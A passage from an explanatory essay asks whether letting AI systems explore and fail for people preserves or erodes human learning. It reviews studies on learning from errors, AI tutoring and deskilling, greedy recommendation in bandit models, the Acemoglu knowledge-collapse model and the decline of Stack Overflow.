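The method also works only if the agent finds out that it has failed. GAIA provides this feedback by comparing each answer with a correct one, but elsewhere it may have to come from a user. If an agent orders the wrong equipment for the restaurant and learns of its error when the cook complains, the mistake has already harmed the cook. To spare people this harm, an agent has to fail before it gets access to their money.

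### Whether the knowledge reaches people

Letting AI systems explore for us would be a poor substitute for human error if only machines learned from it. The best evidence that people can learn from it too comes from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines what happened to human play afterwards, using more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021.

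Researchers used a superhuman Go program to estimate a player's chances of winning after each move, and compared these with the chances after moves the program would have made. This required generating 58 billion alternative game patterns. Scientific American reports that the quality of human decisions had stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after the AI victories of 2016 and 2017. Players also started making previously unrecorded moves earlier in their games. Such moves had on average been worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but afterwards they were associated with better play.

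This is encouraging, because players might have ended up just copying the machine. But the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, and Shin and colleagues say only that it may have. A Go program graded the moves, so a player could also have scored well by memorizing the replies it rated highest, without understanding them. And professionals kept playing and losing their own games. The study therefore suggests that a machine's trials can add to human practice, but it doesn't show that they can replace it.

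People also need a way to learn what the machine has learned. AlphaZero can show a chess player its chosen move but can't explain it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal workings for patterns that correspond to chess concepts. They kept the concepts that were missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and the grandmasters became better at solving such positions after studying AlphaZero's moves.

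Four players, all among the best-prepared students in the world, are too few to say how well this would work for others. Solving selected positions is also easier than using a new idea in a tournament. Still, the study shows that people can learn at least some of what a machine learned from millions of its own games. A team of researchers had to extract that knowledge first, and there may be less incentive to do this work when people can ask the machine for the next move.

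### Where machines cannot fail for us

If a loop's score is wrong, the system may record a failure as a success and build on it. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for inorganic materials, reported that it had made 43 new compounds. *Nature* later published a correction. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the laboratory now deserves credit for making compounds it had aimed for, under corrected criteria for identifying them, but not for a settled discovery of 43 new materials. More robots would not have solved this problem, because researchers would have judged the additional materials by the same flawed criteria.

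One remedy is to keep checking the score against real results. *Janus* (2026) is designed for problems where real tests take a lot of resources. A language model writes scoring programs that take few resources to run, and the system fits them to the real results it has so far. It keeps or drops each program according to how well its rankings match those results. This reduces the number of real tests, but somebody still has to run some.

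Machines could test some parts of the restaurant well. An automated kitchen could ferment two hundred small batches at different salt levels and temperatures, measure their acidity and bacteria, and throw out the unsafe ones before anyone ate them. Software could also test the accounts against thousands of combinations of rent, prices and bad winters, which would probably show that the lease was unaffordable.

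The town's taste is much harder to simulate. Suppose the software assumes that 40 percent of first-time diners will come back, when the true figure is 10 percent. Running the simulation a million times would only make the wrong answer more precise. An AI could play the townspeople, but it would have to base their reactions on how people elsewhere have responded to other food. Their actual reactions are the kind of knowledge that Hayek argued does not exist until people act.

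The cook would learn more from a weekend market stall. If 20 of her first 200 customers came back, the true rate would be between about 6 and 14 percent, allowing for the usual margin of error, far below the 40 percent in the simulation. This would be imperfect evidence, because someone who won't return for a jar of pickled turnips might still return for dinner. An AI could help plan the stall and analyze the sales, but people would have to eat the food, and the cook would lose some money if they disliked it. In cases like this, delegating exploration to an AI makes the human trial smaller and better informed but doesn't eliminate it.

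A machine's trial is least useful for finding out what someone values. The cook may think she wants her own kitchen and discover that she hates managing four employees, or that she would happily earn less to keep running it. A simulation has to assume how much she would enjoy the work, so it cannot reveal this to her. To score versions of the restaurant, an AI also needs to know whether she would prefer a larger profit or a free Sunday, and she may not know this yet herself. Other cooks could tell her what the life was like for them, which would help to the extent that she resembles them. She could also run someone else's kitchen for a month. She would still be doing the trial herself, but if it went badly she would lose a month and keep her savings.

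## Do people learn better from their own errors?

The cook could spend a month in someone else's kitchen with an AI that catches her errors before they spoil anything. She would keep her savings, but she might learn less than a cook who ruined a few batches. Sunstein thinks it is a question of fact whether a kind of mistake teaches people enough to justify its harm, and psychologists have much evidence on it. Their results can look contradictory because some studies compare people who tried and failed with people who never tried, while others compare people who failed with people who succeeded.

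### How a corrected error helps memory

Psychologists used to think that errors mostly got in the way of learning. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, recall that B. F. Skinner equated errors with punishment and that Albert Bandura wanted learners to avoid "the costs and pain of faulty effort". Later experiments mostly found the opposite. According to Metcalfe et al. (2024), making an error usually helps people remember the right answer, as long as someone then tells them what it is.

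Janet Metcalfe, a psychologist at Columbia University, reviewed possible reasons why errors help people learn in a 2017 article, *Learning from Errors*. One is that surprise makes people pay attention, which could explain why they are especially likely to remember a correction if they were sure of their wrong answer. Another is that guessing calls up related knowledge, which people can then connect to the right answer.

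*Learning from one's own errors and those of others* (Metcalfe and Xu, 2017) describes an experiment which suggests that the guess has to be the learner's own. People learned pairs of related words, such as "ocean" and "beach". Those who guessed freely, with a word such as "wave", remembered "beach" better afterwards. But when the researchers forced people to produce "wave" by supplying its first two letters, they remembered "beach" worse. Metcalfe and Xu explain this with a theory called reconsolidation, which holds that a correction can alter a memory only during a short time after someone retrieves it.

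Three experiments, with 33, 34 and 29 people, tested this. Groups of three joined a video call, and the experimenter asked general-knowledge questions, usually picking one person to answer before giving the correct answer. In all three experiments, people later recalled more answers to questions they had been asked than to questions someone else had been asked. When tested a week later, people whose own wrong answer had been corrected did better than people who had heard someone else's wrong answer corrected, by somewhere between 6 and 28 percentage points. People who had been asked but said nothing had no such advantage.

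The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People tend to guess when they know something about a topic, and that knowledge could help them remember the answer anyway. In the first experiment, people who answered questions themselves did no better than people who just listened to questions and answers. *Don't make the same mistake twice*, a study of children learning mathematics, found that children who recalled their past errors, or were reminded of them, corrected fewer errors than children who studied only the right answers.

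### Failing before the lesson

Remembering a word is very different from understanding why a restaurant is losing money. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, has studied errors in the classroom with a method he calls productive failure. Students try to solve a problem before learning how, and usually fail. The teacher then builds on their attempts to explain the standard solution.

In *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021), Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies in which some students tried problems before a lesson and others had the lesson first. Trying first improved students' understanding and their ability to apply it to new problems by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who tried first would outscore about 64 percent of those who had the lesson first. Trying first made no clear difference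 to how well students carried out routine procedures.

Younger students, in second to fifth grade, did slightly better when the lesson came first, possibly because they knew too little to make useful attempts. Having the lesson first also seemed to help students learning general skills, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment.

Sinha and Kapur also estimate that the true effect is 0.87 after correcting for publication bias. This is hard to accept, because journals that reject disappointing results inflate the average effect, so a correction should normally reduce it. Their method relies on statistically significant results, which tend to come from studies with larger effects, so the uncorrected figure of 0.36 is safer.

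They found larger effects where teachers followed Kapur's design more closely, for example by discussing the students' own failed solutions. But the studies that followed it closely were mostly the less rigorous ones. Experiments that changed only the order of problem and lesson met 32 percent of the design's criteria on average. Classroom studies met 77 percent, but their groups could also differ in other ways, such as having different teachers, so it is hard to know how much the design itself contributed.

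Both groups in these studies solved problems and had a lesson, so the results are about the order of the two. Students who fail first and then get help tend to understand more than students who get the help first. This is a reason to worry about an AI that explains the solution as soon as a student opens the exercise, but not about one that waits until the student has tried it.

Error management training applies a similar idea to adults at work. Trainees get difficult tasks and little guidance, so they make many errors, and the trainer tells them things like "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Keith and Frese combined 24 studies, with 2,183 participants, that compared this method with training that did not encourage errors. Nearly all were laboratory experiments. On average, the group encouraged to make errors did better by 0.44 standard deviations.

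The advantage depended on when and how the researchers measured it. During training, the people encouraged to make errors performed no better than the others. Afterwards, they were 0.2 standard deviations ahead in studies that tested them on tasks like those they had practiced, and 0.8 ahead in studies whose tasks needed a new solution. An employer who looked only at performance during training could choose the worse method.

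Much of this benefit seems to come from working things out alone. The advantage fell to 0.19 when the comparison group also explored the task without guidance but was not encouraged to make errors. Some studies found the opposite effect. In one that taught people to search a database, those who followed step-by-step instructions did about 0.75 standard deviations better than those encouraged to make errors. Keith and Frese suspect that people learn less from errors when the task does not make clear what went wrong, but their test of this was inconclusive.

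If they are right, the cook would learn more from her errors in the kitchen than from her errors in business. A batch with too little salt goes soft within days, and she can try again with more. A bad lease may take two years to ruin her business, and by then she could also blame the menu or the weather. Most of the 24 studies taught people to use software, where people can usually spot errors quickly and undo them easily, so the studies offer little guidance about leases.

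### When people stop paying attention

People can learn from an error only if they pay attention to it. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reported five studies, with 1,674 participants, in which people answered questions with only two possible answers. The researchers told some people that they were right and others that they were wrong. Either message revealed the correct answer, but people who heard that they were wrong remembered less on a later test. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think those people had stopped paying attention.

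A German team replicated this and looked for its limits. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) asked 520 people to guess the meanings of symbols in an invented script, such as which of two symbols meant "animal", and then tested them on the same symbols. In the first of two experiments, participants would earn 50 cents for each correct answer on the test. Those told that their guesses were wrong scored no better than chance, while those told that they were right scored 1.23 standard deviations higher.

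The researchers told other participants that they already had the full $2 and would lose 50 cents for each wrong answer. The payment was the same, but the gap shrank to 0.26, which is small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, the gap fell from 0.71 to 0.31 when the researchers stated the right answer explicitly, though this drop could also be due to chance (p = 0.084). *Learning from failure* (2024), which reports six experiments with 1,306 people, found that the disadvantage disappeared when people were briefly taught the rule behind the answers. In some conditions, those who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded.

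These studies conflict with Metcalfe's less than they seem to. People know nothing about an invented script, so a wrong guess doesn't bring any useful knowledge to mind. The studies also make different comparisons. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach show that people can learn less from failure than from success, but both of their groups had to guess. If an AI gives people the answer at the start, they don't have to guess, so they lose the chance to succeed unaided.

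Their later review, *You Think Failure Is Hard?*, suggests two reasons failure often teaches so little. People look away from it to protect their self-esteem, and it provides less direct information than success does. The cook can repeat a turnip recipe that turns out well, but a bad result rules out only one recipe among hundreds. People also overestimate how often others recover from failure, so a manager who lets a trainee fail may expect too much from the failure.

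### Surgeons and other people's failures

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars at most. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied 71 heart surgeons as they took up a new, less invasive kind of operation, which they performed more than 6,500 times over ten years. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died, and looked at how each surgeon's results changed with experience.

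Surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but more after their colleagues' failures than after their colleagues' successes. KC and colleagues account for this with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. A surgeon who loses a patient may blame the patient's condition and so change nothing. If a colleague loses a patient, the same surgeon may blame the colleague's technique and take care to avoid it.

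Surgeons could learn from their own failures, and they learned more if they had already had many successes or if colleagues in the same organization had also had failures. One possible reason is that experienced surgeons find it easier to admit responsibility.

The study was observational, so it cannot rule out other explanations. Death is also a crude measure of error, because some patients die after excellent surgery, and a surgeon may be right to change nothing after such a death. Harvard has since concluded that Francesca Gino, a co-author, committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. It would help if an independent team repeated the analysis.

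If the result holds, it is encouraging for the idea of letting AI systems fail on people's behalf, because people don't have to protect their self-esteem when a machine mismanages a simulated restaurant. Keith and Frese describe a study of firefighters that supports the same idea. One group discussed accounts of fires in which the commander had made errors, and another discussed success stories. The first group later identified more of the problems in new cases.

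But the surgeons were watching people who did the same job. If an AI fails, the cook may conclude that machines don't understand food, and ignore the lesson. The surgeons also had plenty of practice, which must have helped them see what their colleagues' failures meant. And in Metcalfe and Xu's experiments, people remembered more after their own corrected errors than after someone else's. So an AI's failures may help people who already do the work, but may be a poor substitute for a beginner's own attempts. People also have to see the failures. If an AI shows the cook only its best menu, she learns little about the ones it rejected.

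### Practicing with an AI that has the answer

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI help affects learning among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, and published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some classes practiced mathematics with their usual materials, some with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a tutor built on the same model. The tutor gave hints that teachers had helped design and avoided giving away the answer.

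In the practice sessions, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. When all of them then took an exam without AI, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, and students who had used the tutor scored about the same.

The tutor avoided the harm, but its students showed no clear gain on the exam, even though they had more than doubled their practice scores. Comparing the two chatbots also doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because the tutor's instructions included the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot had to work them out and often got them wrong.

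At Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar experiment with adults, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

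The programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them without the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, which is consistent with people learning to debug by fixing their own errors. But these programmers also had to write more of the code themselves, and they may have learned from that instead. Everyone took the quiz the same day, so it didn't measure how much they would remember months later.

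Other results are milder. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. The AI hadn't reduced their learning, but an employer could have overestimated their knowledge from their better work. In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, talking to an AI helped people judge new claims while they had it, but they became worse at judging them on their own. The study had no comparison group, so the decline could have had another cause, such as boredom or harder claims. At Penda Health, clinicians with an AI tool made fewer errors even before it alerted them, which suggests that AI help can also teach people.

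The order of events may explain some of these differences. Trattner cites three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanation if it came without a recommendation, and from a correct explanation that followed their own answer. But if they answered and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were simply told whether they were right. Perhaps people skip the explanation when they also get a recommendation.

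### Why checking may matter more than failing

In October 2026, Trattner published his own theory of what people lose when they accept correct answers from an AI. The theory concerns people who practice judging claims with an AI's help and then read a correct explanation from another source. He has so far tested it only in simulations.

Suppose someone claims that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial studied trained athletes. The AI correctly answers that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy this answer without learning anything. To learn how to judge the next claim, she has to check for herself whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. Trattner assumes that she learns from this check even if she gets it wrong, as long as she then sees the explanation.

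The theory predicts that people will check less as they come to trust the AI. If someone starts out believing that the AI is right a share ρ₀ of the time, and then sees *n* verdicts of which *m* prove correct, her new estimate of its reliability is

(κρ₀ + *m*) / (κ + *n*),

where κ is the weight she gives to what she was first told. Suppose she heard that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and gives this as much weight as 10 verdicts. After 20 correct verdicts in a row, she will estimate its reliability at (8 + 20) / 30, or about 93 percent.

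In the model, a person's learning grows by 1 unit for each claim she checks and by a smaller amount for each explanation she reads without checking. If that smaller amount is 0.1, a person who checks 30 of 40 claims gains 31 units, and one who checks 10 gains 13. Both then forget some of what they learned. A nearly perfect AI could therefore leave people with less skill than one they know to be unreliable, because they would check fewer of its claims. Trattner calls this the "accuracy paradox".

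He expects the paradox to disappear if people cannot complete the task without checking. For example, the AI might say that the evidence on the sports drink is insufficient, then ask which change to the trial would alter that verdict. Copying the verdict would not answer this question. An AI could likewise tell the cook that her lease is unaffordable and ask her which term would have to change.

This idea is useful because it separates making an attempt from making an error. If Trattner is right, people need to work on a problem before they see the explanation, but they do not need to fail at it, let alone suffer the consequences. Much of the evidence on productive failure and error training is consistent with this, since both required people to think for themselves. The theory's weakest assumption is that an explanation alone teaches little. Beginners often learn well from worked examples,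 as Trattner acknowledges. If ε were 0.8 in the example above, the two people would gain 38 and 34 units, so the choice between checking and copying would hardly matter.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

The students in Turkey had not yet learned the mathematics, whereas experienced professionals who rely on AI risk losing skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss among 19 experienced doctors at four colonoscopy centers in Poland, which introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before the centers introduced it and some in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

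The study compared two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them, so the fall in adenoma detection may not reflect lost skill. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it remarkably fast. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors may also have grown used to waiting for the AI to point things out, a habit they might lose after a week without it. A test of lost skill would have to follow the same doctors for some time after removing the AI.

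There is less direct evidence about people who never acquire a skill because AI has taken over the work that used to teach it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) is based on interviews conducted in March 2026 with 14 people in South Korea: six software engineers with at least six years of experience, and eight students or recent graduates who had not yet started work. According to Yu and Moon, senior engineers now use AI for many of the small jobs they once gave to juniors, such as fixing minor bugs. These jobs had little value in themselves, but juniors learned from them because they could make errors without doing much damage.

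Yu and Moon think neither side can easily fix this. Using AI is so normal in university classes that students feel they have little choice, and the seniors and juniors see the problem differently. This is plausible, but they found their participants through personal and professional contacts, and none of the eight juniors could describe a first job from experience. AI may also get too much of the blame for the shortage of entry-level jobs. Yu and Moon note that prospects in the entry-level occupations most exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

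Never acquiring a skill is probably worse than losing it. The Polish doctors have seen thousands of colonoscopies and would probably recognize what they were missing if they practiced again. A doctor who trained entirely with AI might not know what to look for, or realize that the AI had missed something. Employers may also find it harder to notice that a doctor never learned a skill than that a doctor lost one. They can compare an experienced doctor's results this year with last year's, but they have no earlier record for a beginner.

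Many lost skills hardly matter. Few people can still do long division quickly, but calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. Losing a skill matters more when the AI may be unavailable or when the person is expected to catch its errors. In an experiment by Shaw and Nave that Trattner cites, correct AI advice made people about 25 percentage points more accurate, and wrong advice made them about 15 points less accurate. If these effects were the same however reliable the AI was, its advice would help on average as long as it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Almost any current system would meet that standard. But even if the advice helps on average, a hospital still needs doctors who can judge for themselves when it is wrong.

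A skill can also matter because other skills depend on it. The cook may never need to add up a column of figures again, but if she has never worked through her own accounts, she may not understand why a busy restaurant can run out of cash. She could ask an AI to explain it, but she would first have to realize there was something to ask.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies separates the benefit of trying from that of failing, or the benefit of failing from that of living with the consequences. One experiment could separate all three. Suppose 2,000 people are learning to manage a restaurant's finances on realistic practice accounts, and researchers randomly divide them into five groups. Everyone gets the same problems, spends the same time on them and eventually sees the same explanations.

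| Group | What happens with each problem |
|---|---|
| Answer first | The AI gives the answer and the explanation before the trainee tries |
| Error stopped | The trainee commits to a decision, and the AI stops it if it is wrong and explains why |
| Error allowed | The trainee's wrong decision takes effect, and the explanation comes after the practice restaurant loses money |
| Another person's error | The trainee watches a recording of someone in the "error allowed" group, then sees the explanation |
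| No AI | The trainee works alone and reads the explanation at the end of the session |

With 400 people per group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The researchers would test everyone without AI after a week and after six months, using familiar and new problems. In another test, the trainees would work with an AI that sometimes gave bad advice, to see who noticed. The researchers would also have to track everyone who dropped out, since failure might drive away the weakest trainees.

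If the "error stopped" group did better than the "answer first" group, that would suggest that trying helps people learn. If it did as well as the "error allowed" group, an AI could stop people's errors at the last moment without reducing what they learn. But if people learned much more when their errors took effect, those who want to leave people free to make mistakes would have much stronger evidence than they have now. The recordings would show how much people can learn from someone else's failure.

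Testing experienced managers would require a separate experiment, in which some used AI for a year and then worked without it for several months. Their skills might recover within days, or not at all. Neither experiment could show whether losing real money teaches people more than losing pretend money, because no ethics committee would let researchers bankrupt real restaurants.

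## Does good advice to each person leave everyone knowing less?

An adviser can give each person the best advice available and still leave the group worse off than it needed to be. This can happen even if the adviser is unbiased and well informed, because its advice also determines what people try, and therefore what anyone learns.

Suppose a million people ask the same AI how to ferment turnips at home. Everyone knows that method A works half the time. Method B is new and works 70 percent of the time, but nobody knows its success rate, so the AI starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. It recommends whichever method has the higher expected chance of success, choosing B if they are tied, and users report how each batch turned out.

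### How one spoiled batch can settle the matter

After *s* successes and *f* failures with B, the AI's estimate of B's success rate is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2). This falls below one half as soon as failures exceed successes, and the AI then stops recommending B. Nobody uses B after that, so the estimate cannot change and the AI never recommends B again.

Let *p* be the probability that B's failures ever outnumber its successes. The first batch has a 30 percent chance of spoiling, which puts failures ahead immediately. If it works, failures have to draw level and then get ahead, and each of these steps also has probability *p*. So *p* = 0.3 + 0.7*p*², which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The correct solution is 3/7, because B works more often than it fails, so its successes may build a lead that they never lose. The AI therefore abandons the better method about 43 percent of the time. In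 most of these cases, the first batch spoils and nobody tries B again.

If the AI drops B, nearly a million people use a method that works 50 percent of the time instead of 70, so about 200,000 more batches spoil. Averaged over all cases, including those where the AI keeps B, the loss is about 85,700 batches. Nobody would notice anything wrong, because the AI predicts that A will work half the time, and it does.

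A planned test would almost certainly prevent this. If the AI gave B to 200 people regardless of the early results, the chance that fewer than half of their batches worked would be about one in a billion. Somebody would have to persuade or pay 200 people to take part, but because B is better, the test itself should spoil no more batches than A would. If B had never worked, the test would have spoiled about 100 more batches than A.

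Testing B is worthwhile on the evidence the AI has at the time, even though it does not yet know that B is better. Suppose the first batch spoils. The AI's estimate for B falls to one third, but it still gives B a one in four chance of beating A. Testing B on 200 more people would lose about 33 batches on average, while what the AI learned would save about 41,000 among everyone who came later.

But it is worthwhile only for the group. The second person to ask does better with A, and an AI that serves her own goals, like Sunstein's choice engine, should tell her so.

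### Greedy choice

Computer scientists use "greedy" to describe always choosing the option that looks best. They study such choices in problems called multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, and have long believed that greedy choice usually fails. In the turnip example, the AI starts with no data about B, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that starting with plenty of data does not remove the problem.

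In this model, people arrive one at a time, see every earlier result, and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each option starts with *N* recorded results. If the options are so similar that these results do not reveal the better one, the chance that everyone picks the worse one is at least a constant times 1/√*N*. A hundred times as much initial data therefore lowers this minimum only tenfold. The expected loss also grows in proportion to the number of people, whereas the best known methods limit that growth to the logarithm of the number.

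People who are wary of uncertain options face the same minimum chance of failure. But a small share of optimists can greatly reduce the loss, because they keep trying the option that others have given up on. This gives some mathematical support to Hayek's warning that majorities can stop the few who try unusual things. An AI that corrected every overconfident entrepreneur could therefore harm the group.

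Banihashem and colleagues cite work showing that greedy choice can do very well when people differ enough from one another. If method B looks best for people with cold kitchens, they will keep using it, and their results may show that it works in warm kitchens too. Personalized advice could therefore lead to some exploration by accident. But the cited results rest on strong assumptions about how one person's outcome carries over to another, and they don't help if B looks worse to everybody.

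People might also explore for their own benefit if they expect to make the same choice several times. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied this case, using people who try several prompts on an AI as one example. Each person knows all the earlier results and plans a fixed number of choices as well as possible. The group can still get stuck on the worse option, however many choices each person gets. One exception is when each option always gives the same result and people care only about the better of two tries. The first person will then try both, and everyone after that will know which is better. But in the standard case, where results vary and each attempt has a small cost, people explore too little because they ignore those who come later.

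### When people stop working things out

The AI in the turnip example at least learned from every batch. Good advice could also make people put less effort into learning, and some of what they would have learned would have been useful to others. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how restaurant leases work, is the same for everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much rent the cook can afford, concerns one person's situation. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, just as an accurate list of symptoms is useless to a doctor who knows nothing about disease.

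People acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A cook who works through her lease mainly wants to understand her own position, but she also learns a little about leases in general, which other cooks could use. She gets no reward for this contribution, so she makes only as much effort as her own restaurant justifies. The AI provides context-specific knowledge, so as its advice improves, the cook gains less from working things out herself and adds less to what everyone knows.

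Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's estimates. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge now, *g* the precision that people's effort adds, and *d* the variance that changes in the world add before the next period, for example through new laws or new diseases. The precision in the next period, *X*′, is then given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *g*) + *d*.

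Suppose *X* is 5, *g* is 5 and *d* is 0.1. Effort raises the precision to 10, and changes in the world bring it back down to 5, since 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. General knowledge stays level only because people keep replacing what goes out of date. If good advice permanently reduced *g* to 2, *X* would gradually fall to about 3.6.

But *g* may not stay there. Effort is less worthwhile when people have less general knowledge to combine it with, so a fall in *X* reduces effort, which reduces *X* again. The size of the decline depends on the elasticity of effort, or how strongly people respond to the reward for it. With an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

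Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an elasticity of 4 is the dividing line. When very little general knowledge is left, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people make is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. Suppose the elasticity is 6 and *X* halves. The effort needed falls to a quarter, but the effort people make falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

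When the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but does not cause an irreversible collapse. Above 4, a society whose general knowledge starts below a tipping point eventually loses all of it, while one that starts above that point keeps a good deal. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Past a certain accuracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level.

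Under fairly mild assumptions, people's long-run welfare is highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy. Improving poor advice helps people more than the resulting loss of general knowledge hurts them. Once the advice is good, more accuracy adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of it is left.

### Making the advice worse on purpose

This suggests an odd policy: a regulator adds random noise to AI advice so that people have a reason to keep learning. If general knowledge has fallen too low, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely until people have rebuilt it. It then permanently limits the AI's accuracy to the level that is best for welfare. MIT Stone Center's public summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), calls this two-phase policy necessary "in general", but in the paper, the first phase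 is unnecessary if people still know enough.

The argument for this policy is weaker than it looks, because Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future. Losses during the moratorium, such as less accurate diagnoses for patients, therefore count for nothing, however many years it lasts.

The regulator would also have little room for error. In the model, the cost of effort rises with effort to the power α, and the tipping point exists only if α is below 1.25. When very large numbers of people pool their knowledge, the best level of accuracy approaches 1/α of the complete-collapse threshold, or more than 80 percent of it. A regulator who set the limit 25 percent above the best level would then cause the collapse the policy is supposed to prevent. Nobody knows how to measure the best level or the threshold for a real AI system.

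Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI systems that produce some of the general knowledge, which they call synthetic data when it comes from AI. In the example above, if AI added 2 units of precision in each period and people added nothing, *X* would settle at about 3.6 instead of zero. They think this is most realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. But they hold the AI's contribution fixed, so better personal advice still reduces general knowledge by discouraging people from contributing. If better AI also discovered more, general knowledge might grow.

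In another version, better AI also helps people pool what they know, which offsets some of the harm. The main conclusions hold only if pooling does not improve too quickly.

Other models support parts of this argument. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a model in which people can work, use AI or do nothing. The AI gets worse as developers retrain it on AI-generated material, and this can make everyone worse off. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses simulations of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. The paradox is an older finding that easy copying may not improve a population's average success, because people who copy do not check whether the world has changed. In the simulations, it persisted when people could copy an AI that learned from them. It disappeared when people whose copying had failed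 could learn for themselves, which suggests that people need to keep that ability.

### What the model leaves out

Hollis Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that everyone in the model is the same age and learns for the same reason. Evolutionary anthropologists have argued that humans live long past childbearing age because grandmothers help younger relatives survive. Robbins thinks older experts do something similar for knowledge. A senior surgeon who trains residents or writes a textbook produces general knowledge as her main job, so good AI advice about her own cases would not remove her reason to produce it.

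Such experts would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data, and even a few of them would keep general knowledge from reaching zero. In the equation above, if they supplied 1 percent of the original effort and everyone else stopped, *X* would settle at about 0.7 instead of 5. That is surprisingly high for so little effort, but people's typical error would still nearly triple.

Robbins's argument also depends on there always being older experts. Today's experts learned by doing junior work, but the senior engineers Yu and Moon interviewed now give much of that work to AI. These experts might preserve knowledge for thirty years and then have no successors.

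In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) accept that people may learn too little because they ignore the benefits to others, but doubt that this will lead to collapse. Their most important objection is that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies a lot. Doctors must keep training to keep their licenses, however good the AI is, while someone fixing a spreadsheet may stop learning as soon as she can.

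They also argue that AI already contributes general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. AI can also make it easier for people to share what they learn. A programmer who would never have written up an obscure bug might let an AI do it for her. If so, people could put in less effort and still produce more shared knowledge.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They point out that people have worried about new ways of handling knowledge since Socrates complained that writing would ruin memory, and that these worries mostly proved wrong. But they admit that AI may be different, because it can do the reasoning as well as store the result. Their political objection to blurring advice is more convincing. No company wants to make its product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a limit. The critics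 would rather help people share and check knowledge, which also improves welfare in the original model.

### Stack Overflow goes quiet

Most of the evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. The number of new questions per month peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). It had fallen to 109,120 by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and to 969 by September 2026.

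Almost half of the fall in questions happened before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only cause, but the decline was much faster afterward. If questions had kept falling at their 2014 to 2022 average of about 7 percent a year, there would still have been roughly 80,000 in September 2026.

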